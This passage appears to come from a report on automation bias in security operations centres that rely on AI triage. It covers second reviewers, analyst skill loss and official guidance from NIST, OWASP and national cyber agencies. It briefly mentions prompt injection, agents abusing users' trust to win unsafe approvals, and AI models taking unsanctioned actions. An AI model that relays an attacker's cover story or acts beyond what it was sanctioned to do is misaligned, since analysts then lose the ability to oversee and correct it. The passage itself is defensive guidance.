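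Two analysts are unlikely to make their mistakes independently, since an email that fools one will tend to fool the other, particularly if both see the same verdict. Pairs of students in Skitka's experiment did not perform significantly better than individuals. A second reviewer makes most sense for a few decisions with serious consequences, and should judge the evidence before seeing the first analyst's answer.

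A second model costs much less than a human reviewer but shares more of the first model's weaknesses. It also shares any gaps in the first model's evidence, as happened with the attack that AIDA's reviewers missed. Any reviewer, whether a person or a model, should therefore be able to run new searches.

### Practising without the tool

Analysts who rarely investigate from scratch may lose the ability to notice that a model has skipped a step. A regular shift without the model would preserve some of that skill and prepare the SOC for an outage. It would also show how many errors analysts make on their own, which the SOC needs to know to work out how many the model causes.

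The evidence for this is indirect. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that constant use made them less able to check output, but the interviews didn't measure skill. One shift in twenty would take up 5% of an analyst's time and slow the queue that day. Practice on ordinary alerts could also teach analysts to dismiss alerts too readily, because nearly all are harmless and analysts aren't corrected when they wrongly dismiss one. Moosmann and colleagues' half-hour exercise is a better example to follow, because it used past cases with known answers.

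### What official guidance recommends

Official bodies mostly agree that people should check a model's output. They are less specific about how to tell whether the checking works.

In December 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile*. One of its three focus areas is the use of AI in defence, and the draft warns that AI can give confident but incorrect answers and that attackers can manipulate it. Based on the draft, National Law Review recommends guardrails and human review for AI-assisted tools. NIST held a workshop in January 2026 to inform the next version.

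OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* recommends checks against trusted outside sources, interfaces that state the model's limits, and reviewers trained not to over-rely on AI. Training has some support from Skitka's experiments, where it reduced errors of commission. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection stayed first, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP advises designers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

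A separate OWASP list for agents includes "human–agent trust exploitation", which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes as abusing users' trust to get unsafe approvals. A cover story that an agent passes on to an analyst would fit that description.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, show where the key parts of an answer came from, and leave the operator to decide when a human must approve an action. Audits should combine human review with automated analysis of the logs. The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they don't settle whether triage qualifies. Most alerts are low-risk, but nobody knows which ones are until someone has investigated them.

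The NCSC has since advised that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC issued advice that again called for human oversight, along with sandboxing and tightly controlled access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace the interim advice.

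The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its Canadian, New Zealand and UK counterparts wrote the guidance closest to a SOC's daily work, published on 27 May 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* is the New Zealand edition. The agencies tell buyers to ask vendors how they prevent automation bias among analysts and how the product communicates low confidence, and to look for features that encourage people to challenge the AI. Before relying on a tool, a SOC should test it on its own systems with incomplete data and malicious activity, and rehearse what to do when it fails.

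A buyer concerned about automation bias would learn more from a vendor's test results than from a list of features, which any vendor can supply. The buyer could ask what share of planted wrong verdicts analysts accepted in a test, and whether those verdicts included threats wrongly labelled harmless.

The May guidance would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Closing an alert seems to meet these conditions because an analyst can reopen it with a click, but the analyst must first discover that closing it was a mistake. This problem appears in the agencies' own example, where a SOC gradually gains confidence in a platform's ability to suppress false positives and its analysts respond faster to the remaining alerts, but nobody checks the suppressed ones.
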